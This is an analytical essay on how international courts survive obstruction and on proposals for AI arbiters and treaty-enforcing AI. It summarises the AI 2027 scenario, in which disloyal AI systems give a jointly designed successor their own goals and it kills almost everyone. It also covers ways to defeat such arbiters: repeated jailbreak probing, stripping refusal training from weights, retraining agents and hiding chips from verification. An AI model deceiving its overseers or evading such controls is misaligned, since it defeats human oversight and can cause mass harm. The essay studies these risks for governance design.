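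President Trump's first term fits this explanation. *Trump's defiance of international institutions* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) reports that only a minority of the institutions he challenged declined seriously or collapsed. *The West Must Act Decisively* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) credits other Western governments with accommodating some American demands and defending the institutions on others. The Appellate Body was one of the hard cases, because the EU could lead in creating a substitute but could not fill the empty seats.

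The American withdrawals of 2026 are a much larger test. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every international organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 then announced withdrawals from 66 bodies, including the UN's main climate treaty (cited by the United Nations University, UNU 2026). That number is equal to more than an eighth of all the departures counted since 1914, but the comparison exaggerates the change, because many of the 31 UN bodies on the list are offices or funds that states support without formally joining. It is too early to know how many of the 66 will shrink or close.

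The United States did not include the WTO in the list. It can block appointments there only while it remains a member, so it would have lost that power by withdrawing. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025) that leaving should damage a state's reputation, because others see it as breaking a commitment. A member that stays and obstructs may avoid some of this damage, and its obstruction will not appear in a count of departures.

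### Whether dependent tribunals do better

Posner and Yoo based their claim that states do better with tribunals they control partly on statistics. They scored a small group of international tribunals for independence and compared how often states used them, how often losers complied and how well the underlying treaties worked. They found little sign that independence helped. They treated the successful European courts as a special case because European states were building something close to a political union.

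Helfer and Slaughter objected that this set aside some of the best evidence against the claim and that the comparison left out other independent courts. They also thought that use and compliance were poor measures of a tribunal's effectiveness. Compliance rates in particular depend on which disputes reach the judges.

Suppose a dependent tribunal hears ten disputes that both sides agreed to submit, and the losers obey nine of the rulings. A court with compulsory jurisdiction hears the same ten disputes, and the losers again obey nine rulings. It also hears 20 disputes that the defendants wanted to avoid, and the losers obey half of those rulings. The court's compliance rate is 63 per cent (19 out of 30), compared with the tribunal's 90 per cent, but it has produced ten more rulings that the losers obeyed.

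Later figures on the use of international courts mostly support Helfer and Slaughter. Karen Alter, in *The New Terrain of International Law* (2014), counted about two dozen permanent international courts, which had issued more than 37,000 binding rulings by the end of 2011, over 90 per cent of them since the Cold War. States had therefore not turned away from standing courts. However, most of the rulings came from the two large European courts, which Posner and Yoo had already excluded.

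Members brought about 300 trade complaints in the 47 years of the GATT, when a loser could veto a ruling. That is about six a year, compared with 24 a year at the WTO before appeals stopped. The WTO also had more members and covered more subjects, so its stronger courts do not explain the whole increase. The members that created the MPIA in 2020 had just seen an independent court fail, but they still chose a similar body over letting the parties pick the arbitrators.

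The evidence on compliance is less favourable. The European Implementation Network, which tracks judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, has reported that close to half of the leading judgments from the preceding ten years had still not been fully implemented. These are often hard cases that require a government to change its laws, so a dependent tribunal might not have done better. Settling the question would require comparing both kinds of tribunal on similar disputes between similar states, which no one has done.

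Figures on use and compliance are also of little help in predicting the resistance that Posner and Yoo expected independent judges to provoke. At the Appellate Body, use and compliance both looked good for years.

### Who resists courts, and how often it works

*Backlash against International Courts* (Mikael Rask Madsen, Pola Cebulak and Micha Wiebusch, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of resistance. In pushback, a government or national court objects to particular rulings and tries to change the direction of the case law. In backlash, the opponent attacks the court's authority or tries to restructure or close it. The United States moved from pushback to backlash at the WTO when it stopped objecting to individual judges and instead refused to appoint any.

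Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer compared three attempts to weaken African courts in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (2016):

| Court | Government that resisted | What the judges had done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| West African (ECOWAS) | The Gambia | Ruled for journalists who alleged detention and torture | Other members rejected limits on the court |
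| East African | Kenya | Intervened over the choice of Kenya's members of a regional assembly | The court survived, with new rules on appeals, deadlines and removing judges |
| Southern African (SADC) | Zimbabwe | Ruled for farmers whose land the government had taken | The leaders suspended the court and ended private suits |

Of the three governments' attempts against regional courts, one failed, one partly succeeded and one succeeded. Alter, Gathii and Helfer attribute the difference to how well regional officials, parliaments and civil society groups mobilised to defend each court. None of the three governments was a great power, so each needed the support of other governments. A dominant member with a veto over appointments does not need that support, and lawyers and campaigners in other countries have less influence on it.

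Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers also chose cases in which a government had made a credible attack, so the cases don't show how often a controversial ruling leads to one. Most unwelcome rulings probably bring only complaints, delay or partial compliance.

Erik Voeten's *Populism and Backlashes against International Courts* (2020) looks at which governments go further. International courts often protect people whom populist leaders attack, such as unpopular minorities or property owners cast as a corrupt elite. Populism also gives leaders a reason to reject the court itself, since foreign judges are overruling "the people". Voeten's examples make this plausible. It fits Zimbabwe's campaign well, but less so the American blockade, which presidents of both parties continued and which arose from disputes mostly about trade remedies.

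Resistance can also work without changing a court's rules. Øyvind Stiansen and Voeten found in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020) that the European Court of Human Rights became more deferential towards established democracies after some of them had criticised it. Britain, for example, had refused for years to follow a 2005 judgment against its ban on prisoner voting. A more cautious court may face less backlash, but in a count of attacks or closures, its caution would look like stability. The court may also be correcting earlier overreach, which the statistics cannot distinguish from giving way to pressure.

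### Where the statistics and the cases disagree

There are few international courts, and very few have died. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists 47 organisations on the eve of the First World War. Two were judicial, and one of these had ended by 1929. This was presumably the Central American Court of Justice, which five states had set up in 1907 with US encouragement. In 1916 and 1917 it ruled against Nicaragua over a treaty that gave the United States rights to a canal route and a naval base. Nicaragua rejected the rulings, the United States kept its treaty, and the court closed in 1918 when its ten-year mandate ran out.

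Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats the war as the probable cause of death for every organisation that ended in those years. If her list includes the court, she attributes its death to a shock, while the case record suggests that the causes were a dominant state and an expiring mandate. There are so few courts that the classification of one can change the result for the whole category.

| Feature | Across many organisations | In the case records |
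|---|---|---|
| Large staff | Goes with a much lower risk of death | Staff cannot appoint judges or renew a mandate |
| Many members | Goes with survival | 132 WTO members could not restart appointments |
| Majority voting | Goes with survival after about ten years | Would have prevented the blockade of the Appellate Body |
| Flexible treaty terms | No detectable effect | Some protect a body and others expose it |
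| Departure of a strong member | Usually survivable | The United States did more damage by staying in the WTO |

The disagreement over flexibility may come from how researchers define it. Debre and Dijkstra put rules for amending a treaty in the same category as clauses that end it after a fixed period. Amendment rules can help an organisation adapt, but expiry clauses let one state end a body by refusing to renew it, as Russia did with the expert panel on North Korea. If so, these opposite effects could cancel out when averaged. Security exceptions, such as the one in USMCA, may both help and harm.

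States also choose these features together. Treaties that let members outvote each other are more likely to let them leave, probably because governments want a way out if they keep losing. In a simple comparison, part of the effect of one feature could then look like an effect of the other. As with the change from NAFTA to USMCA, the states that accept strong rules may also be those that already expect to obey them.

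Formal death is a particularly poor measure for courts. A policy brief by Gray proposes comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones, and distinguishes stagnation and change from decline or death. For the WTO, this method would record the fall in new disputes and the end of appeal rulings, while a count of dead organisations would still class it as alive.

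## Proposals for AI arbiters and AI treaty bodies

An AI system already helps decide disputes, though only between parties that agree to use it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private non-profit that runs arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

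Neither company in such a dispute builds or runs the system, or can switch it off to escape a bad result. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner can ask a national court to enforce the award. An arbiter between rival governments would have no such court to enforce its rulings. Nobody has tried any of the proposals for managing without one, so they are evidence only of what their designers intend.

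### Making an institution last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution faithful to its founding rules for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

A written treaty leaves later readers to argue about cases its drafters did not foresee. An institution could instead store an AI system that understands what the drafters meant, and consult it when such a case comes up. Error-correcting codes would preserve the stored system exactly, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

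AI systems could also do all the institution's work in place of human staff, who have other loyalties. Because these systems might drift from the original rules as they learn, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest consulting freshly reset copies on important decisions and letting several copies vote. If three copies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading a rule, the majority would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But voting would not correct a mistake that all three made because of the same flaw in their training. The researchers offer it only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend.

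The institution would also have to survive attack. They argue that this is feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself, but they say little about whether governments would want to do so. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a two-step process in which decision-makers first give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and then the power to do so.

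A dominant member could refuse to take the second step. Once it had handed over that power, it could no longer stop the institution. That would solve a rising state's commitment problem, but it would also give the dominant member good reason to hesitate, since it would be giving up its outside option permanently. If the members later disagreed about a rule, the AI would apply the founders' meaning, unless the founders had allowed for amendments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that such permanence would be dangerous if the founders chose the rules badly.

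### A jointly designed system in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes such a handover between rivals. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are in an arms race, and each depends on a superhuman AI system. They agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to uphold their treaty. However, the two older systems design it, and neither is loyal to the government it serves. They give the successor their own goals, and it later kills almost everyone.

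In the scenario, both governments rely on AI systems to assess whether another AI system is safe. This problem is milder with human judges, whose motives are familiar and whose past rulings governments can read. The two governments also cannot settle a later disagreement with each other about the treaty, because by then neither controls the system that enforces it. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that a joint system would act against its makers.

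### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and his co-authors propose a less drastic idea called treaty-following AI. States would agree on a treaty and build their own AI agents to refuse any instruction that would breach it. A military planning agent, for example, would decline to help with a deployment the treaty prohibits, even if its own government ordered it.

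Under this arrangement, the states do not need to build a single arbiter together or trust a foreign judge. But each state still controls its own agents and could retrain them, replace them with agents that obey every order, or give the forbidden task to people. The other parties would therefore need a way to check which system was actually running.

The parties would also need to agree on what the treaty means. American and Chinese agents could both apply the same text faithfully and still interpret it differently, as trade lawyers did with the WTO's rules on dumping. If the parties had not agreed on whose interpretation counts, each agent would in effect decide whether its own government had complied.

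### What arms control offers as a model

Other researchers have proposed bodies run by people to control AI. Akash Wasil and colleagues studied precedents for such bodies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which presents case studies of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. They examined each agreement's purpose, powers, governance and record of non-compliance, and drew lessons for AI about verification, the balance of power between nations and keeping up with fast-changing technology. The case studies describe human institutions, so they offer possible designs but do not test them on AI.

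The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful case because its drafters planned for obstruction. Any member can request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A dominant member would therefore need 31 other council members to vote to block an inspection. But no state is known to have used the procedure, so it is uncertain whether a powerful state would admit the inspectors.

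### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone could show that it was safe.

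The treaty's main limits are on how much computation developers use to train an AI system. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models used in 2025, and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make the limits enforceable, states would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors could visit.

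An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do the daily work. The Council would decide by consensus, and each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run between the two limits | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
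| Inspect a suspected site | The whole Council | No inspection |
| Appoint the Director-General | The whole Council | No appointment |
| Adopt a budget | The whole Council | No new budget |
| Keep an emergency rule for more than 30 days | The whole Council | The rule lapses |
| Find that a party broke the agreement | Apparently the whole Council | No finding |
| Amend the agreement | The whole Council | The old text stays |

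In the first row, disagreement stops the dangerous activity, whereas in most of the other rows it stops enforcement. If the Chinese inspector in the first row distrusts an American training run, the run cannot begin, and the United States gains nothing by obstructing. Scher and colleagues, for example, took their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default rule, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site.

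They chose consensus because they wanted the Council to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and doubted that either power would join a body that could overrule it. The permanent members of the Security Council made the same bargain in 1945. Consensus also makes the limits hard to relax, because a government under pressure from its AI companies could not raise them without its rival's agreement.

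But an old limit can become too loose without anyone raising it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, well below the banned level. The agreement restricts research partly to slow this down. If some banned research continued, the Director-General could lower the limit at once, but either power could let the change lapse after 30 days. A member that wanted to weaken the agreement might only need to refuse updates.

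The draft has two fallbacks if the Council cannot act. The United States and China would each keep monitoring the other with its own satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could also take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The Council would review the action afterwards, though an attacker that sat on the Council could presumably block a finding against itself.

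Protective actions would make the agreement less dependent on a working Council. They would also leave the two strongest members to decide for themselves when to use force, which is roughly what states do without an enforcement body. The threat would be believable against a weak state, but a strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of war that the Security Council veto is meant to avoid.

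Either power could leave on 12 months' notice, after handing over or disabling its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that such rules are hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the main text. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

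### A veto for researchers

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto that would block harmful acts, whereas most vetoes in international bodies block enforcement. This veto resembles the power of either inspector in the draft agreement to stop a training run. Universities, funders and scientific conferences would set up committees that could stop military uses of AI research. Communities that such uses would harm, including people under heavy surveillance, would have an equal vote. A committee could act only when a case met conditions set in advance, such as a credible risk of breaches of international law, and opponents could appeal its decision.

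One paper argues that ethics reviews fail because nobody in a long chain of organisations has both the power and the duty to stop a project. It illustrates this with a small model that divides responsibility equally among *n* organisations and assumes that each additional one cooperates with probability 0.95. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then 0.95ⁿ⁻¹/*n*, or about 13 per cent with six organisations. With a veto, the paper sets this share at 100 per cent. Because the model assumes this improvement, it cannot show that a real veto would work.

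The committees would need no treaty, so they would be easier to create and to remove. A university could rewrite its contracts, or a government could fund the same research at an institution without a committee. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile interests could capture the committees. They present nuclear inspections as a successful precedent, but the International Atomic Energy Agency could not make Iran readmit its inspectors.

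### Where one party could stop two of these designs

The draft agreement and the joint system in *AI 2027* would both depend on the same five things as existing enforcement bodies.

| What it needs | Draft agreement | Joint system in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| People in its seats | A Director-General whom both powers accept | Designers at first, and perhaps nobody later |
| A mandate in force | A treaty with no end date | A treaty between the two governments |
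| Jurisdiction | Both powers stay in the agreement | Both governments retire their old systems |
| Money and services | A budget that both powers accept | Chips and electricity in both countries |
| Someone to carry out rulings | States that admit inspectors and impose penalties | The system itself, after the handover |

Under the draft agreement, one power could stop the technical body from updating limits by blocking the appointment of a Director-General, through whom the body proposes new ones. The Council has to agree on each appointment, and the term is four years, renewable once. The draft names no authority to make the appointment if the Council can't agree, and it doesn't let a Director-General stay until a successor arrives. The United States used the same gap to block the appointment of the WTO's appeal judges. Because the term is renewable, a Director-General would also face the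 same pressure as judges who need reappointment.

The joint system would be most vulnerable through its supply of chips and electricity. During the handover, either government could disable it alone by cutting power to the machines on its territory, then go back to its old system. After the handover it might be unable to do so, if the new system controlled the power stations and the weapons. A government with doubts would therefore have to act early, before the system had much authority.

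### What the United States and China are discussing

The two governments that these designs depend on have agreed to much less. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also promised a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China's statement instead calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*), though Beijing's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

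According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify a warning or what information each side would share. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

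In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session there.

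Bessent announced an understanding between Trump and Xi after they met on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

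Neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen understanding creates a judge, an inspector or a penalty. Scher and colleagues would start with similarly modest measures for transparency and confidence-building, and add stricter controls later. The understanding might limit what an AI arbiter could do. It would allow an arbiter that only judged whether a state had broken a treaty, but not one that could order a military strike without human approval. Bessent's wording leaves open whether an AI system could impose economic penalties by itself.

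## Which protections would carry over to an AI arbiter

Each feature that helped a court or council survive worked against a particular kind of obstruction. To judge whether such a feature would protect an AI arbiter, we have to find its closest AI counterpart and ask how a dominant member could get around it. Nobody has built such an arbiter, so this is reasoning by analogy, but recent research on verification and AI reliability bears on several of the steps.

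| Feature | AI counterpart | Compared with the original | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity in office | The current version runs until the parties install another | Stronger against expiring terms, weaker against ageing | Withholding updates, computing power or data |
| Outside appointment | A neutral office or a draw by lot picks the auditors and the next version | Probably weaker | A pool of experts that depends on one or two states |
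| Automatic effect | Machines carry out a ruling without a vote | Stronger inside monitored facilities | Hidden chips and forged evidence |
| Money pledged in advance | A third party holds money or computing power | Weaker against a fast-growing state | Growth that makes the deposit trivial, or force |
| Execution by domestic courts | National courts and the parties' own AI systems apply rulings | Weaker | Retraining the systems or switching them off |
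| Substitute bodies | The remaining parties run a copy | Faster to set up, with the same limited reach | A departed party that ignores it |
| Permitted exceptions | Limited opt-outs and an agreed way to correct the arbiter | About the same | Exceptions that cover every important dispute |

### An arbiter whose term does not end

An AI arbiter need not have a fixed term that an opponent can wait out, as the United States waited out the terms of the WTO's appeal judges. But it may regularly need software updates and renewal of its computing contracts, its access to evidence about what the parties are doing, and its certification that it still works properly. A party that can block any of these has much the same power that the United States had over appointments. A continuity rule would therefore have to cover all of them, for instance by keeping the computing contract and the inspectors' access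 in force until the parties agree on new arrangements.

A government can also cut off an AI model without altering it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. A British minister said that customers in Britain had also lost access and that this raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports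 that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had added a filter against the reported jailbreak.

An arbiter that ran only on one party's territory would be just as exposed. Running it in several countries at once would help if the machines outside the hostile country could handle the full workload.

An arbiter that stays in use without updates also becomes easier to fool. Scher and colleagues distrust today's models partly because jailbreaks are easy to find, and Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to them is not yet possible. A party with its own copy of the arbiter could privately test thousands of versions of an argument and submit only one that worked, which it could not do with a human judge. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts would give the party about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

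### Choosing the auditors and the next version

Charles Moons could settle appointments at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal because both governments had accepted an arrangement giving him that power. It may be harder to find such a person for AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building trusted checking devices into AI chips, partly because it would be extremely difficult to find or create an organisation that all major powers trust with such authority.

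Few people can audit an advanced AI system, and many of them probably work in the United States or China. Drawing auditors by lot would stop a party from picking its friends, but one country could still dominate a panel. If six of ten qualified auditors come from one country, a random panel of three will have a majority from that country two times in three. The parties could prevent this by allowing each country only one auditor on a panel.

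Random selection works better for hardware, because inspectors can test many identical devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest sending security chips to randomly chosen testing facilities and thoroughly examining about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors sampling at this rate would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one.

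They also suggest that two rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification. Both processors would sit in the same device, which would lock down if their outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. This arrangement prevents secret manipulation, but it gives each bloc a kind of veto, because either could stop the device by changing its own processor's output. Adding a third processor and requiring only two matching outputs would remove that veto.

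Auditing the arbiter's judgment is harder than auditing its chips. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why an AI system made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike those in its training. Auditors can therefore find faults by testing but cannot rule them out. They must also check that the system in use is the one they tested. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

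Choosing a successor matters even more than choosing auditors, because a new version could have a bias that the old one lacked. AI systems already help build other AI systems, and Patell and Guest warn that a system with reliable safeguards might still help build one without them. The outside office would have to audit each new version from the beginning and find out which AI systems helped make it.

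### Rulings that take effect without a vote

Mexico and Canada won the right to retaliate over American car rules but never used it. An arbiter that could itself restrict computing power or release money would not have to rely on the winning country, which may be afraid to retaliate.

The necessary technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts proposed mechanisms by feasibility, places hardware off-switches and remote disablement among those that still need research and development. A cruder method is to cut the electricity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a complete shutdown reliable for chips in monitored facilities, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But they assess only technical feasibility. The operator might be in the territory of the state that had just lost the case, and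 that state could block the shutdown.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes another idea from the literature. The parties would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key. No state could shield its own machines from a penalty. But a party could also withhold its key when the arbiter had found no breach, so this would automate retaliation more than the enforcement of rulings.

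None of these methods works on chips the arbiter does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as violations come to need less computing power, the detection of hidden chips will fail before other controls do. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site could therefore hold about 600 times the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues before satellites reliably found it.

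Sales records and informants can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Governments with spies and inspectors would find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites, but they would also face deliberate concealment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions placing a data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use, or pumping its heat into a large body of water. It recommends combining several methods, since none is foolproof alone.

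Penalties that take effect without a vote also make false alarms more dangerous. Patell and Guest compare an automatic penalty on AI systems or weapons with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. A guilty state may be able to escape the penalty if the parties can halt it, but if they can't, forged or mistaken evidence could lead to disaster. Each side also has reason to argue for triggers that it privately knows how to fool.

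Narrow triggers are easier to make safe. A device can determine whether it has crossed a border much more reliably than whether a state has launched a first strike. Similarly, an arbiter could impose a small fixed penalty immediately when a state refuses an inspection, but leave accusations of bad faith to a slower procedure with human review.

### Money and computing power in escrow

Iran's security account worked because Iran no longer controlled the money when the Tribunal ruled. In this kind of escrow, a third party holds assets that the owner loses if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could use such an arrangement to reassure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival with powerful AI.

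If the deposited assets were returned on a fixed date, the United States could behave well until then and attack the next day. One proposal is to deposit computing power instead. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. The deposit could last indefinitely because the United States could still use the chips.

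Setting the size of the deposit is harder. A deposit raises the one-off cost of disabling the arbiter, but that cost has to keep up with what the party could gain by acting alone. Suppose a country deposits assets worth 2 per cent of its yearly output, and AI then makes its economy grow by 30 per cent a year. After five years the deposit is worth about 0.5 per cent of output. The parties could require a deposit that grows with the economy, as Patell and Guest suggest, but then the protection would depend on continued payments, and Iran stopped making such payments in 1992.

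An aggressive state might also take its assets back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the state would have to strike its victim and the holder at the same time. That is harder than striking only one, though perhaps not much harder for a state with a large lead in AI.

Escrow also gives the host country leverage over the owner. A dominant member would probably accept only a host it could pressure, so everyone else would have less confidence in the deposit.

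### National courts and the parties' own AI systems

Treaty-following AI agents are the nearest AI counterpart to the national judges who apply EU law. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses giving such agents special rules of interpretation and a body that settles what the treaty means. An AI arbiter could be that body, answering questions from each state's agents much as the Court answers questions from national judges. American and Chinese agents would then at least work from the same interpretation.

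But an agent has far less protection from its own government than a judge. A ministry could retrain its agents quickly, perhaps without anyone outside noticing, whereas Poland needed new laws to put pressure on its judges. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a user can escape a commitment built into an agent's weights simply by shutting the agent down. *Mind The Gap* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty with the proposal, which assumes that an agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse.

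National law could provide some of the missing protection. If a statute allowed ministries to use only agents that outside auditors had certified, a government that wanted obedient agents would have to repeal the statute or break it openly, and its own courts might intervene. This would help most in countries whose courts are willing to rule against the government on security matters.

### Running a copy

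WTO members took about four months to create the MPIA after the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals. The remaining parties to an AI arbiter could start running a copy of it much sooner, with the same training and record of past rulings. A dominant member would then gain less by threatening to shut down the original.

The copy would share the MPIA's main limit, which is that it could not bind a party that had left. It would also lose whatever evidence that party used to supply. The departing party might have a copy of its own, which it could retrain and present as the true arbiter. Other countries would then see two systems with the same origin giving opposite rulings.

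Someone also has to store the spare copy, and anyone who can read its weights can search them for weaknesses. The parties could encrypt the copy and split the key, so that starting it would require the parts held by any three of five parties. No single party could then start the copy or prevent the others from using it, though three could start it against the wishes of the other two.

### Exceptions and corrections

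Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an AI agreement that leaves them too little control, because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This short notice period would let members respond if an outsider started to catch up. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets 12 months' notice, which would give the remaining parties longer to prepare for a departure.

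If each state could decide for itself when a security exception applies, as in USMCA, the arbiter would have little power over the most important disputes. But a dominant member may refuse to join if the arbiter decides. As a compromise, a state could invoke an exception on its own authority, but only publicly, for a limited time and with compensation to the states it harmed.

The parties also need a lawful way to correct the arbiter that they would actually use, unlike the WTO members' power to adopt their own interpretations. They could overrule a single decision by vote, which would be visible to everyone and leave the system intact. They could also change the system itself, which would affect every later case. An outsider may be unable to tell whether such a change is a repair or sabotage, because both alter the same weights.

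The suspension of Fable 5 raised a similar doubt. The government cited national security, but its letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and found that other public models could discover the same software vulnerabilities. The government may still have been right to be cautious. But a party could give the same reason to stop an arbiter that was about to rule against it, and the other parties would find that reason hard to check.

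Making the system impossible to change would prevent sabotage but also make every mistake permanent. Patell and Guest note that many researchers think the ability to modify a system's goals is needed to reduce the risk of accidents.

### A yearly recertification with one objector

A made-up example shows how the default rule affects this trade-off. Five parties, A to E, must recertify their arbiter each year. The arbiter hears 40 disputes a year. A sound arbiter would decide all 40 correctly, and a faulty one would get 10 wrong. This year E objects to recertification. E may have found a real fault or may only expect to lose a case, and the other parties do not know which.

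- If the certificate lapses without consensus, E can stop the arbiter alone. All 40 disputes then go undecided.
- If the certificate continues without consensus, E can stop nothing, because only a unanimous decision would withdraw it. But if the arbiter has a fault that favours A, A can keep it in service for as long as it likes.
- Under a majority vote with outside auditors, E needs two allies. Suppose the parties follow the auditors' advice, and the auditors miss a real fault 20 per cent of the time and report a fault in a sound arbiter 5 per cent of the time.

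| Rule | If the arbiter is sound | If the arbiter is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses without consensus | 40 undecided disputes | 40 undecided disputes |
| Continues without consensus | No harm | 10 wrong rulings |
| Majority vote with auditors | 2 undecided disputes on average | 2 wrong rulings and 32 undecided disputes on average |

The best rule depends on how much worse a wrong ruling is than no ruling. Suppose an undecided dispute does 1 unit of harm and a wrong ruling does *w* units. If E is equally likely to be right or wrong about the fault, the expected harm is 40 when the certificate lapses, 5*w* when it continues, and 17 + *w* under the majority vote.

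| Harm of a wrong ruling (*w*) | Lapses | Continues | Majority with auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 19 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 27 |
| 30 | 40 | 150 | 47 |

An arbiter that only publishes findings could keep operating by default, since states can ignore a bad finding. If it can shut down data centres or start a military response, a wrong ruling may be worse than a year of undecided disputes, so the arbiter should stop when the parties are in doubt.

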